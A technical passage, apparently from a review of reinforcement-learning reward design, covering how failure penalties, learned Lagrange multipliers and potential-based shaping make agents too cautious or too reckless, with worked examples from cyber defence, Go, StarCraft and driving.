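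The gap is wide in the abstract simulator, where the 95% confidence interval is 1.38 to 2.63 for the best reward and 5.10 to 7.32 for the reward with action penalties. In MiniCAGE the gap is small, and the intervals for the simple positive reward and the standard reward overlap slightly, but the standard reward did clearly better in the worst 5% of results. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to the goal as the default, partly because they expect such rewards to lower risk. Results from the abstract simulator support that expectation, but those from MiniCAGE, which is more realistic, don't support it for the worst outcomes, which matter most if losses are very unequal.

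The two best reward functions include positive rewards for good outcomes, while the other three contain only penalties. To find out whether this explained the results, the researchers subtracted 1 from the simple positive reward at every step, so that the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so the change lowered every policy's total by the same amount and did not affect their ranking. On a network of ten machines with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents found the best possible policy with either version. With a random move order and decoys, the negative version did slightly worse, with 1.22 compromised machines compared with 0.99 for the positive version.

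They also tried the opposite, rewarding the agent with 1 for each *uncompromised* machine. With the attacker moving first, this left 1.64 machines compromised, close to the 1.82 under the matching penalty and well above the 0.90 under the simple rewards. The sign of the reward was therefore not the main cause.

Shifting the reward did cause trouble, but for a different reason. The researchers' standard version of PPO applied a single limit on update size to the policy and the state-value estimates together. A shifted reward caused large errors in those estimates, which used up most of the limit and left the policy almost unable to change. Most of the effect disappeared after the researchers gave the two parts separate networks and limits and tuned some settings. A developer could easily have blamed the penalties for this fault in the learning software.

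The fault-locating test gives different results for different rewards. When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, agents trained on the simple positive reward had a perfect return of 100 and restored a machine at every step, so the network was clean at the end of each step. One can calculate what this policy would have earned under the three negative rewards and compare it with what agents trained on those rewards earned, averaged over network sizes.

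| Training reward | Return of agents trained on it | Return of the restoring policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for each compromised machine | −493 | 0 |
| The same, plus penalties for actions | −658 | −50 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 0 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the agents failed to learn a policy that would have scored far higher on their own training reward. The last reward is itself flawed, because it gives the same perfect return to the restoring policy and to agents that lose about ten times as many machines.

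In MiniCAGE, the evidence suggests that the problem lies in the reward rather than in learning. Bates and colleagues scored all their agents on the standard CAGE 2 reward. Agents trained on that reward averaged −0.99 per step, while agents trained on the simple positive reward averaged −1.37, so the alternative policies gave no sign that learning had failed. The order reverses for the median, which was −1.09 for agents trained on the standard reward and −0.97 for those trained on the simple one. The agents trained on the simple reward usually do better, but occasional disruptions of the operational server lower their average. The average is the right measure for this test because it is what training maximizes.

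That doesn't make the standard reward wrong. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect the server above all else may be to sacrifice other machines, which they consider untenable in a real network. They also suggest that better tuning might have prevented the disruptions. Agents that received both +1 for a clean network and −1 for a disruption came very close to the standard agents, at −1.01, so the two goals may conflict less than they first appear to.

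### The defender with the best reward

Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately set up a sharper conflict. They added an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server to a CAGE 2 network of 16 machines and left all three out of the reward. They then trained five defenders with PPO for 500,000 steps each, against an attacker that switched at random between the machines that counted toward the reward and the three servers that didn't. They evaluated each defender over 100 episodes of 200 steps against several kinds of attacker.

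The main separate measure, *resilience drop*, combines the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability from successful attacks on the three servers. Lower is better. The table gives results against an attacker that wandered through the network looking for these servers.

| Defender | CAGE 2 reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches the network | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the CAGE 2 reward | −588 | 0.61 |
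| Trained with a large bonus for protecting all three servers | −1,146 | 0.01 |
| Switches to protecting the servers after an attack on one | −1,842 | 0.08 |

The agents trained on the CAGE 2 reward earned the highest reward of any defender against this attacker, but the servers would have been just as well off with no defense. On a larger network of 46 machines, the trained agents did slightly worse than the watcher, with a drop of 0.59 compared with 0.56.

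The agents trained with the bonus can serve as the competent reference policy. They protected the servers almost completely but earned much less CAGE 2 reward, so the fault is in the reward. This is expected, because the researchers had removed the servers from it. The experiment doesn't measure how often designers leave out something important by accident, but it shows how completely a good reward figure can hide such an omission, even when compared with a do-nothing baseline.

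The same bonus worked badly on the network of 46 machines. Agents trained with it chose a protective action in only 6% of steps, and the resilience drop was still 0.48. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the agents to learn from. If so, the problem was in how the agents learned. Scoring a handwritten protective policy on the reward with the bonus included could test this.

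Counting how often an agent takes approved actions can't replace measuring the results. One handwritten policy used a formula to rank each available action by how much it protected the chosen servers. On the 16-machine network, it took a protective action at every step, but its resilience drop was 0.09. The agents trained with the bonus took protective actions 89% of the time and reduced the drop to 0.01. The handwritten policy's CAGE 2 reward was −5,492, well below that of the defender that did nothing.

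The last defender in the table follows the reward-trained policy until it detects an attack on a critical server, then switches to the handwritten one. It needs no new training when priorities change, but it reacts only after the damage has begun. It also gave up more CAGE 2 reward and let through more harm than the agents trained with the bonus. It had an advantage on the 46-machine network, where it held the resilience drop at 0.08.

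### Winning and scoring in Go

Go complicates the advice to use a separate measure. Players surround territory, and the higher score wins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and its successors learned from a reward for winning, regardless of the margin. A game of Go almost always has a winner, so these programs can't improve their win rate by leaving games undecided. But they give up points late in games they have already won.

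Morandin and colleagues explain this with a formula for the chance of winning. Let a be the expected lead in points, β a measure of how certain the lead is, and x a number of imaginary bonus points:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(a + x)}}$$

With β = 2 and no bonus points, a program that leads by 6.5 points has a 99.9998% chance of winning. If it gives away two points, its chance is still about 99.99%. The difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is easily lost in the errors of the program's own estimates. If the program instead evaluates the moves as if it had a handicap of 5.5 points (x = −5.5), the good move has an 88% chance of winning and the wasteful one 12%, so the program can easily tell them apart.

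The Go program SAI can choose its moves as if the game were closer than it is. In the extreme setting, it treats every game as exactly even, which makes it play for every point. Without this adjustment, the strong networks playing white beat the weakest opponent by 7.5 points on average. The extreme setting raised that margin by 23.7 points, but it made the program weaker against equal opponents, because it took risks for points it didn't need and overestimated its chances when it was behind.

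The researchers then switched on the point-seeking only when the estimated chance of winning was above a threshold. With the threshold at 70%, the average winning margin against equal opponents rose by up to 5.9 points for black and 8.2 for white, and the program kept most of its strength. A designer could treat a cautious agent similarly, asking for bolder play only where the main goal is already safe.

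The first version of *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained from the start to maximize the point difference on a 9-by-9 board, using the same training procedure that had produced SAI. The program learned to play properly but stopped improving early. After comparable amounts of training, it was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, which corresponds to winning less than one game in 5,000. A strong amateur who studied its games found that it couldn't sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning.

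The published version explains that a player who wants to win should seek uncertainty about the final score when behind. Suppose one move leads to a certain loss by 3 points, while another wins by 1 point 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 15. The second move has an average score of −10.2, so a program that maximizes its average score plays the first and always loses. To someone who cares only about winning, this program is far too defensive, even though nobody set its penalty for failure higher than its reward for success.

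*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports a similar problem in the video game StarCraft II. An agent trained on the game's built-in score sometimes missed its best chance to win because it didn't attack the enemy base. But against a strong computer opponent, a handcrafted reward worked better than a reward for winning alone.

*On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a program that plays the board game Carcassonne by simulating possible continuations before each move. The version that judged simulations by the difference in points won 93 of 100 games against the version that judged them by wins and losses. The program searches afresh at each move and doesn't learn a policy. It ran only 400 simulations, and a point difference may carry more information than a win or loss when there are so few.

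A separate measure can expose a problem even if training on it works badly. Points lost in won games reveal a weakness in a Go program meant to teach, but a program trained to avoid losing them became much worse at winning. A designer who adds the measure to the training reward needs a different one for testing, because the agent can learn to improve its score on the original without doing the task any better.

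## Setting the size of the failure penalty

The most direct way to set the failure penalty is to ask how many successes would make up for one failure. If the answer is four, L is 4. Some people find it easier to say how likely success would have to be before a sensible person would make the attempt. Call that probability p*. Solving the break-even formula for L gives the matching penalty:

$$L = \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

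An answer of 0.8 gives L = 4. If a win is worth W and a draw is worth D, the penalty is

$$L = \frac{p^*W - D}{1-p^*}$$

A designer who penalizes holding by 0.5 must therefore raise the failure penalty L from 4 to 6.5 if the agent should still attack only when its chance of success is above 0.8.

Asking both questions helps because the penalty rises very steeply as p* approaches 1. A p* of 0.98 gives a penalty of 49, 0.99 gives 99 and 0.995 gives 199. Someone who wants to be "about 99% sure" could mean any of these, so for grave failures the number of successes is a more reliable guide.

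For milder failures, the exact size of the penalty often matters little. In the attack-or-hold game, any L between 3 and 5.67 produces the same best policy, because no situation has a success chance between 0.75 and 0.85. If colleagues disagree about L, the designer can calculate the best policy at both ends of their range. They need to resolve the disagreement only if the two policies differ.

Money can serve as a common unit for rewards and penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest stating every effect of a trip as a profit or loss to the people it affects, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a finished trip is worth $20, one death offsets the value of 580,000 finished trips.

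Crashes vary in severity, and most kill nobody, so a single penalty has to be an average. If nine failures in ten each cancel the reward from 2 successes and the tenth cancels the reward from 22, the average penalty is 4 times the reward for a success. A flat penalty of that size gives the agent no reason to prefer mild failures to severe ones. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) makes this objection to driving rewards that penalize a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. It also finds hand-set penalties hard to interpret, because a penalty's effect depends on the size of all the other rewards.

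### Checking a driving reward against human drivers

The same calculation works backwards on a reward that somebody has already written. Knox and colleagues take the returns G of the three trips described earlier and solve for the chance of success p at which driving and parking earn the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The effective L is the loss from crashing divided by the gain from succeeding, both measured relative to the return for leaving the car parked. The table shows four of the nine published rewards that could be tested. The returns follow from the paper's assumptions, and the L column is calculated from those returns.

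| Task | Success | Parked | Crash | Break-even probability | Effective L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.835 | 5.1 |
| Driving through a crowd | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 0.962 | 25 |
| Driving a roundabout | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 | none | – |
| Driving in a simulated town | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | none | – |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper's appendix prints −515.71, which is the value at zero speed. The speed it assumes gives −2,342, and only this figure leads to the published break-even probability.)

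In the intersection task, the effective L is about 5, even though the designers set the collision penalty at 10 and the reward for success at 1. L is below 10 because a parked car loses a little reward at every step until time runs out. A designer therefore has to calculate L from the returns of whole episodes.

The roundabout and town rewards are among the seven that score a crash higher than parking, so they have no break-even probability. The roundabout reward gives points for speed, so a car that crashes halfway has already collected more than 600 points and loses only 10 for the collision. That penalty would have to exceed 661 for crashing to score worse than staying parked.

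To compare the other two rewards with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted the break-even probability into kilometres per collision. The intersection reward favours driving over parking for any car that covers more than 0.11 km per collision, and the crowd reward does so for any car that covers more than 1.02 km. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, but it would still favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimate legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do. Setting the break-even point at those drivers' crash rate would require an L of about 50,000 on the crowd task's 40-metre trips, and a collision penalty of roughly 4.4 million instead of 2,326.

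These distances depend heavily on the assumed length of a trip. If the crowd reward gave the same returns for a 10 km trip, its break-even point would be about 256 km per collision, still only an eighth of the distance for the drunk teenagers. Also, one of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game, where human safety standards don't apply.

All these rewards are too lenient on crashes, so they encourage recklessness rather than over-defensive driving. An agent trained on them may still drive carefully most of the time, since a successful trip earns more than a crash. The leniency matters when the safe choice is to wait. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car behind a fixed obstacle, which may earn more by hitting it than by waiting and losing a little reward at each step for lack of progress.

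Comparing break-even points is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward:

1. Does it reward behaviour thought to help, without a guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged?
2. Does it rank outcomes differently from people who clearly agree on the order?
3. Does its break-even point imply more or less risk than people accept?
4. Does the trained agent show bad behaviour that earns extra reward?
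5. Does it leave out something that matters?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved well?
8. Is the description of the task incomplete, for example in its discount factor or its rules for ending an episode?

A "yes" to any of the first four questions indicates a fault, and a "yes" to any of the others is a warning. For instance, a designer who penalizes both collisions and repair bills counts the damage to the car twice, which makes the effective L larger than intended.

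All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error. If a designer keeps lowering L until the agent engages, the final value depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as on the harm of a failure. Knox and colleagues accept such adjustments when the agent's behaviour has taught the designers something about what they want.

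### The smallest penalty that guarantees a safe policy

Another line of research starts from the behaviour the designer wants and calculates the penalty needed to get it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy fail as rarely as possible, whatever the task's other rewards. They call the corresponding reward for a failure the Minmax penalty:

$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

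Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards per step. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy can take to finish an episode (in this formula, D is not the value of a draw). C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across starting states, in their chances of avoiding failure, and C is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs.

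A riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in ordinary rewards, but it raises the chance of failure by at least C in some state, so a penalty larger than that maximum gain divided by C outweighs any such gain. In the four-state chain described earlier, each step has a reward of −1 and the longest route takes two steps. The agent fully controls where it ends up, so C is 1. The formula gives −2, which matches the threshold found directly.

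The proof assumes that rewards are not discounted, that a failure ends the episode, that an agent can't gain by prolonging an episode forever, and that all failures are equally bad.

"Safe" here means failing as rarely as possible. In the attack-or-hold game, only the policy of never attacking meets this definition. Ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, and an episode lasts one step. The smallest difference in failure probability between two policies is 0.05, the chance that an attack fails in the best situation, so the formula gives a penalty of 1/0.05 = 20.

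The game is a counterexample to the theorem's other claim, that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. Any L above 19 stops every attack, so the formula gives a sufficient penalty but not always the smallest one.

Large penalties look harmless in some theoretical work for a related reason. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy respect the safety constraints, and larger penalties preserve optimality. According to the paper, the smallest such penalty is often impossible to calculate. If an agent can do the task without ever failing, its best safe policy never incurs the penalty, so a larger penalty doesn't reduce that policy's return. If every worthwhile attempt carries some risk, as in the game, a large enough penalty stops the agent from attempting anything.

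The formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* has a similar limit. The penalty must be large enough that the best possible run ending in failure, which earns the largest reward at every step until the harm arrives, scores lower than the worst possible safe run, which earns the smallest reward forever. The proof also requires actions with fully predictable effects, so it doesn't apply to an attack that might or might not succeed.

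Designers rarely know D or C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a method that needs no extra tuning.

This rule could give very different penalties in the attack-or-hold game. At the start, the highest value is 1 and the lowest is 0, so L begins at 1. If the agent often attacks in the worst situation, it learns a value of −0.9 for that situation, which raises L to 1.9. The larger penalty lowers the value further, and L climbs toward 19 if the agent keeps attacking there. If the agent stops those attacks early, L stays low. The penalty therefore depends on the agent's early mistakes as well as on the harm a failure does.

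### Capping the failure rate

Designers can also limit how often failures happen instead of penalizing them. The agent then has to maximize its reward while keeping its average number of failures per episode, c, at or below a cap, d. Researchers call this a constrained problem.

The usual way to solve it uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as an adjustable failure penalty. The agent trains for a while with L = λ. The algorithm then compares the failure rate with the cap and changes the multiplier in proportion to the difference, using a step size η:

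$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - d)\bigr)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent's failure rate is above the cap and falls while it is below. *SGPC* (2026) describes how common algorithms, including a version of PPO, alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such agents usually learn separate value estimates for reward and failures.

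Suppose the designers of the attack-or-hold game cap losses at 2% of episodes. When the multiplier λ is 0, a failed attack carries no penalty, so the agent attacks in every situation and loses half its episodes. As λ rises, the agent stops attacking in the least promising situations, one by one. Once λ passes 3, the agent attacks only in the two best situations and loses exactly 2% of episodes, so λ stops rising. A fixed L of 4 produces the same policy.

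| Cap on losses | Situations attacked | Wins | Equivalent L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 of 10 | 9.5% | 5.67 to 19 |
| 2% | 2 of 10 | 18% | 3 to 5.67 |
| 4.5% | 3 of 10 | 25.5% | 1.86 to 3 |
| 8% | 4 of 10 | 32% | 1.22 to 1.86 |
| 12.5% | 5 of 10 | 37.5% | 0.82 to 1.22 |

A cap lets designers specify a failure rate, which a regulator or insurer may already have given them. The cap also keeps its meaning when other rewards change. If designers double the reward for a win, a fixed penalty of 4 has only the effect that a penalty of 2 had before, while the multiplier settles at a higher value.

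A cap can still be set at the wrong level. For example, a limit of 2% is too strict if a failure is only as bad as a success is good, because the best policy then fails in 12.5% of episodes and succeeds more than twice as often as it would under the limit. Designers who choose a cap should check the multiplier at the end of training and ask whether they would accept it as the penalty for a failure.

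The penalty implied by the cap also depends on how often each opportunity comes up. Suppose the situation with a 0.95 chance of success starts to appear in 40% of episodes. Attacks there alone now lose 2% of episodes, so the cap forces the agent to stop attacking in the situation with a 0.85 chance. Those attacks are no riskier than before, and if a failure cancels four successes, they are still worth making, so the cap has made the agent too defensive.

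A cap on the average also permits a rare disaster in a single episode. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider this unacceptable where a failure would be catastrophic, so they require a failure probability of zero. They enforce it with a filter that replaces any action after which the agent might be unable to avoid failure. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can perform as well as the best policy that never fails. In their simulated tests, the filtered agents never failed during training and performed at least as well as agents trained without a filter. In the attack-or-hold game, though, a perfect filter would block every attack, because even the best attack fails 5% of the time.

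### How a learned multiplier can make an agent too cautious

An agent that never attempts the task satisfies any cap on failures. Never attempting isn't the best policy if some attempts fit under the cap, but an agent can get stuck on that policy during training.

The multiplier makes this more likely because it can rise much faster than it falls. In the game, an agent that attacks everywhere exceeds the 2% cap by 48 percentage points, while one that never attacks is only 2 points below it. Suppose the step size is 1 and the policy adapts so slowly that the agent attacks everywhere until the multiplier reaches 20, after about 42 updates. The agent then stops attacking. Even if it responds perfectly from then on, the multiplier needs about 940 updates to fall to 5.67, where the agent again attacks in two situations. Throughout this time, the agent is over-defensive, but its failure chart looks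 excellent. If its probability of attacking has fallen close to zero, it may never recover.

Chance adds to the multiplier's swings. If an agent's true failure rate is 2%, about 13% of 100-episode batches will have no failures and about 14% will have at least four, and the multiplier will move in response to both. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 episodes.

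Some swings would occur even with perfect estimates. If losses are capped at 3% of episodes, the best policy in the game always attacks in the two best situations and attacks 40% of the time in the third best. No multiplier reliably produces that mixture. With a multiplier just below 3, the agent always attacks in the third situation and loses 4.5% of episodes. With one just above 3, it never attacks there and loses 2%.

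*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem with updating the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier λ minimizes λ(d − c). It is zero if the failure rate c is below the cap d and as large as possible if c is above d, so solving for it exactly makes it jump between extremes. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes the multiplier change smoothly with the failure rate.

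Other remedies come from control engineering. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier, and a PID controller as one established response. Such a controller damps the swings by reacting to the current excess over the cap, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its method. It reports smaller swings and better results than earlier methods, but only in simulation.

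Some methods use a neural network to choose a separate penalty multiplier for each state, so that the agent can be careful near a hazard and bold elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* warns that the network can wrongly extend a heavy penalty to safe states near the hazard. The agent would then avoid those states, and a designer could mistake this for warranted caution unless they tested the states separately.

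Designers can also cap the multiplier, but they then have to choose the cap. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks. It set the cap at the largest value before the average return fell to 75% of the return with no penalty.

In the attack-or-hold game, this rule would limit the multiplier to 1, because at that value the agent already wins only 75% as often as it would without a penalty. Keeping losses to 2% requires a multiplier of at least 3, so the agent could never meet that cap. Designers who limit the multiplier to protect performance should therefore check that the agent can still meet the cap on losses.

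### Fixed penalties compared with learned multipliers

*Algorithm Distillation* also used its tests to choose a fixed multiplier for each task. It chose the value with the fewest violations among those that were below the limit and did not clearly reduce the return.

| Simulated task | Upper limit | Chosen fixed value |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 |
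| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant | 30 | 10 |

The chosen values differ by a factor of 33. In CarGoal, no tested value satisfied the rule, so the paper used the one whose return came closest. Rewards and violations have different scales in each task, which could explain much of the variation and is also why a designer can't copy a penalty from one task to another. The learned multiplier still required tuning, since its upper limit came from the same series of tests.

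*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning generally, objects that training with a fixed penalty solves a substitute for the constrained problem. It cites large-scale uses of learned multipliers, including one that enforced safety thresholds in language models. The objection is convincing if the designers have a limit on failures in mind. If they know instead that one failure cancels four successes, a fixed penalty represents their problem exactly, and training with a limit would solve a substitute for it.

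Learned multipliers have also done worse than other methods in some direct comparisons. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their learned penalty on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal, with any collision ending the episode. They compared it with an unconstrained algorithm and two constrained ones, one of which used a Lagrange multiplier. The constrained algorithms had a cap of zero, the best setting the researchers found. Over ten runs, both constrained algorithms still crashed often, at rates similar to the unconstrained algorithm's. The learned penalty greatly reduced crashes but gave a lower return.

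With a cap of zero, a multiplier can never fall, so the crashes suggest that it rose too slowly or that the policy responded too little. Longer training might have changed the result. The test also suited the new method because the robot could reach its goal without a collision, so even a very heavy penalty did not make the task unattractive.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* reports a similar advantage on four simulated robots that had to run without falling or, in one case, hitting their head. Its agent earned rewards comparable to those of several other methods, including some with Lagrange multipliers, and committed far fewer violations. The agent recalculated its penalty during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. But it also learned a model of the robot's movements and practised with it, which the competing safety methods did not. The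 model may explain much of the difference, so the result is weak evidence that calculated penalties work better than learned multipliers.

When an agent must learn from a fixed set of recordings, the designer can't correct the multiplier by watching new attempts. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as a contest in which one algorithm improves the policy and another adjusts the penalty against it. The paper proves that the result is close to the best possible if both algorithms work well enough. That condition is hard to meet for an over-defensive agent, because recordings with few attempts give little evidence of how often an attempt would fail.

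## Adding rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Even with a well-chosen failure penalty, an agent may never reach the point of attempting the task. One remedy is to add a small reward for progress, but the agent may then pursue that reward instead of the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward to guide it to a destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

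Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Potential-based shaping* generally adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential and subtracts reward when it moves back down. Any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) restates this theorem for arbitrary potentials, as long as they are bounded.

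### Why the extra rewards cancel

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for tasks that end. Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The extra rewards, discounted like all the others, add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel. If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. From any given starting state, shaping therefore changes the average return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

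### A front line in the attack-or-hold game

Adding one step to the attack-or-hold game illustrates this. The agent starts at a base and has to advance to a front line before it can attack. It can also hold at either place until the game ends. There is no discounting, an attack succeeds with probability 0.6, and L is 4. To encourage the agent to advance, the designers give the base a potential of 0, the front line 0.5 and the end of the game 0.

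| What the agent does | Ordinary reward, on average | Extra reward for advancing | Extra reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds at the base | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Advances, then holds | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Advances, then attacks | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The agent earns 0.5 for advancing and loses that 0.5 when the game ends, whether it attacks or holds. An attack is still worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the agent should still hold. A larger potential would make no difference, since the agent would lose a larger amount when the game ends.

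This kind of shaping can therefore help an agent that has not yet discovered how to succeed, but it can't correct a penalty that makes avoidance the best policy. This is useful if the true L is 4, because the designers can encourage exploration without making the agent reckless, but if the true L is 1, the agent is over-defensive and the shaping won't change that.

### Mistakes that stop the terms from cancelling

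The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives 990 for entering the first and about 110 for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward.

Designers can easily overlook that a time limit also ends an episode. Suppose the software resets the potential to zero after an attack but leaves it at 0.5 when time runs out at the front line. An agent that advances and waits then keeps 0.5, so a draw is worth 0.5 instead of 0. By the general formula, the break-even probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which makes the agent more defensive when the designers wanted to encourage it.

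Grześ points out that skipping the extra reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the agent keeps whatever it gained on the way there. The potential has to be zero at the end of the episode. The same state can have its usual potential if it comes up in the middle of another episode.

Leaving out γ causes a similar fault. If the extra reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the agent discounts its return, a later loss of potential is discounted more than the earlier gain. At γ = 0.99, an agent that advances at once and lets the game end 100 steps later gains 0.5 and loses only about 0.18 after discounting, so it gains about 0.32 overall by stalling.

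### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, show why with three states. The agent can go from the first state to the last directly or through the middle one. Any extra reward that isn't potential-based gives the two routes different totals in some case. Suppose it gives the detour 0.2 more, and the ordinary reward is 0.1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is better by 0.1 on ordinary reward alone, but the detour is better by 0.1 when the extra reward is added.

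An extra reward that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. In the original attack-or-hold game with L = 4, a bonus of 0.2 for each attack does so. Among the situations where the agent should hold, the highest success chance is 0.75. An attack there is worth −0.25, so the bonus isn't enough to justify it. If the game also had a situation with a success chance of 0.79, an attack there would be worth −0.05 and the same bonus would change the best policy. A designer who knows the task in detail therefore has more freedom than the theorem suggests, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that are harmless in a given task. Potential-based shaping is safe to use without knowing the success chances.

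### Shaping and risk measures

The cancellation happens within each episode, so it is also useful for risk-sensitive training. If every episode starts in the same state, the shaping lowers every return by the same constant, Φ(s₀). The average over the worst episodes (CVaR) falls by that constant too, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any risk measure that shifts by the same constant as the returns. It may not hold for a measure that treats gains and losses differently relative to a fixed zero point.

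The constant varies with the starting state. This doesn't change which policy has the best average return, because the average shift depends only on how often each starting state occurs, as Grześ shows, and the agent can't influence that. But the variation can change which episodes count as the worst.

For example, suppose the attack-or-hold game has L = 4 and two equally likely situations, with success chances of 0.95 and 0.05. One policy always holds, and another attacks only in the good situation. The designers judge both policies by the average of the worst half of episodes, and they give the good situation a potential of 1 and the bad one a potential of 0.

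| Policy | Worst half, without shaping | Worst half, with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 0 | −1 |
| Attacks in the good situation | −0.2 | −0.25 |

The shaping reversed the ranking. It subtracts 1 from the return of every episode that starts in the good situation, so for the policy that always holds, those episodes become the worst half. Here it makes the agent bolder, but other potentials could make it more timid. The designers can prevent such changes by giving all starting states the same potential, or by adding Φ(s₀) back to each return before they calculate the risk measure.

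### What shaping changes during learning

If the best policy stays the same, any benefit has to come from learning it faster. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on some algorithms as changing their initial value estimates. An agent that learns action values Q(s, a) makes the same updates whether it receives the extra rewards or starts with each estimate raised by Φ(s).

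An agent's starting estimates can determine whether it ever tries to attack. Suppose an agent at the front line has a 90% chance of success. At L = 4, an attack is then worth 0.5 and holding is worth 0. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to hold first.

- If the front line has a potential of 1, the end of the game takes back 1. The estimate for holding drops below 0, and the agent tries an attack next.
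- If the front line has a potential of −1, the end of the game pays out 1. The estimate for holding rises above 0, and the agent goes on holding.

Attacking is the best policy for both agents, but the second may never learn this without some random exploration, which would eventually correct the problem. A designer who wants to remove unwarranted caution should therefore avoid potentials that are too low near an attempt, even though the theorem allows them.

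The basic policy-gradient update described at the start gets no such push, because it uses the return of the whole episode and shaping only subtracts Φ(s₀) from that return. This is the same as changing the baseline, which affects the noise in the updates but not their average. The beginner that stops attacking before it becomes skilled would on average follow the same path with or without shaping. Q-learning, and versions of PPO that use estimates of later states' values, can respond to the extra reward before the cancelling term arrives.

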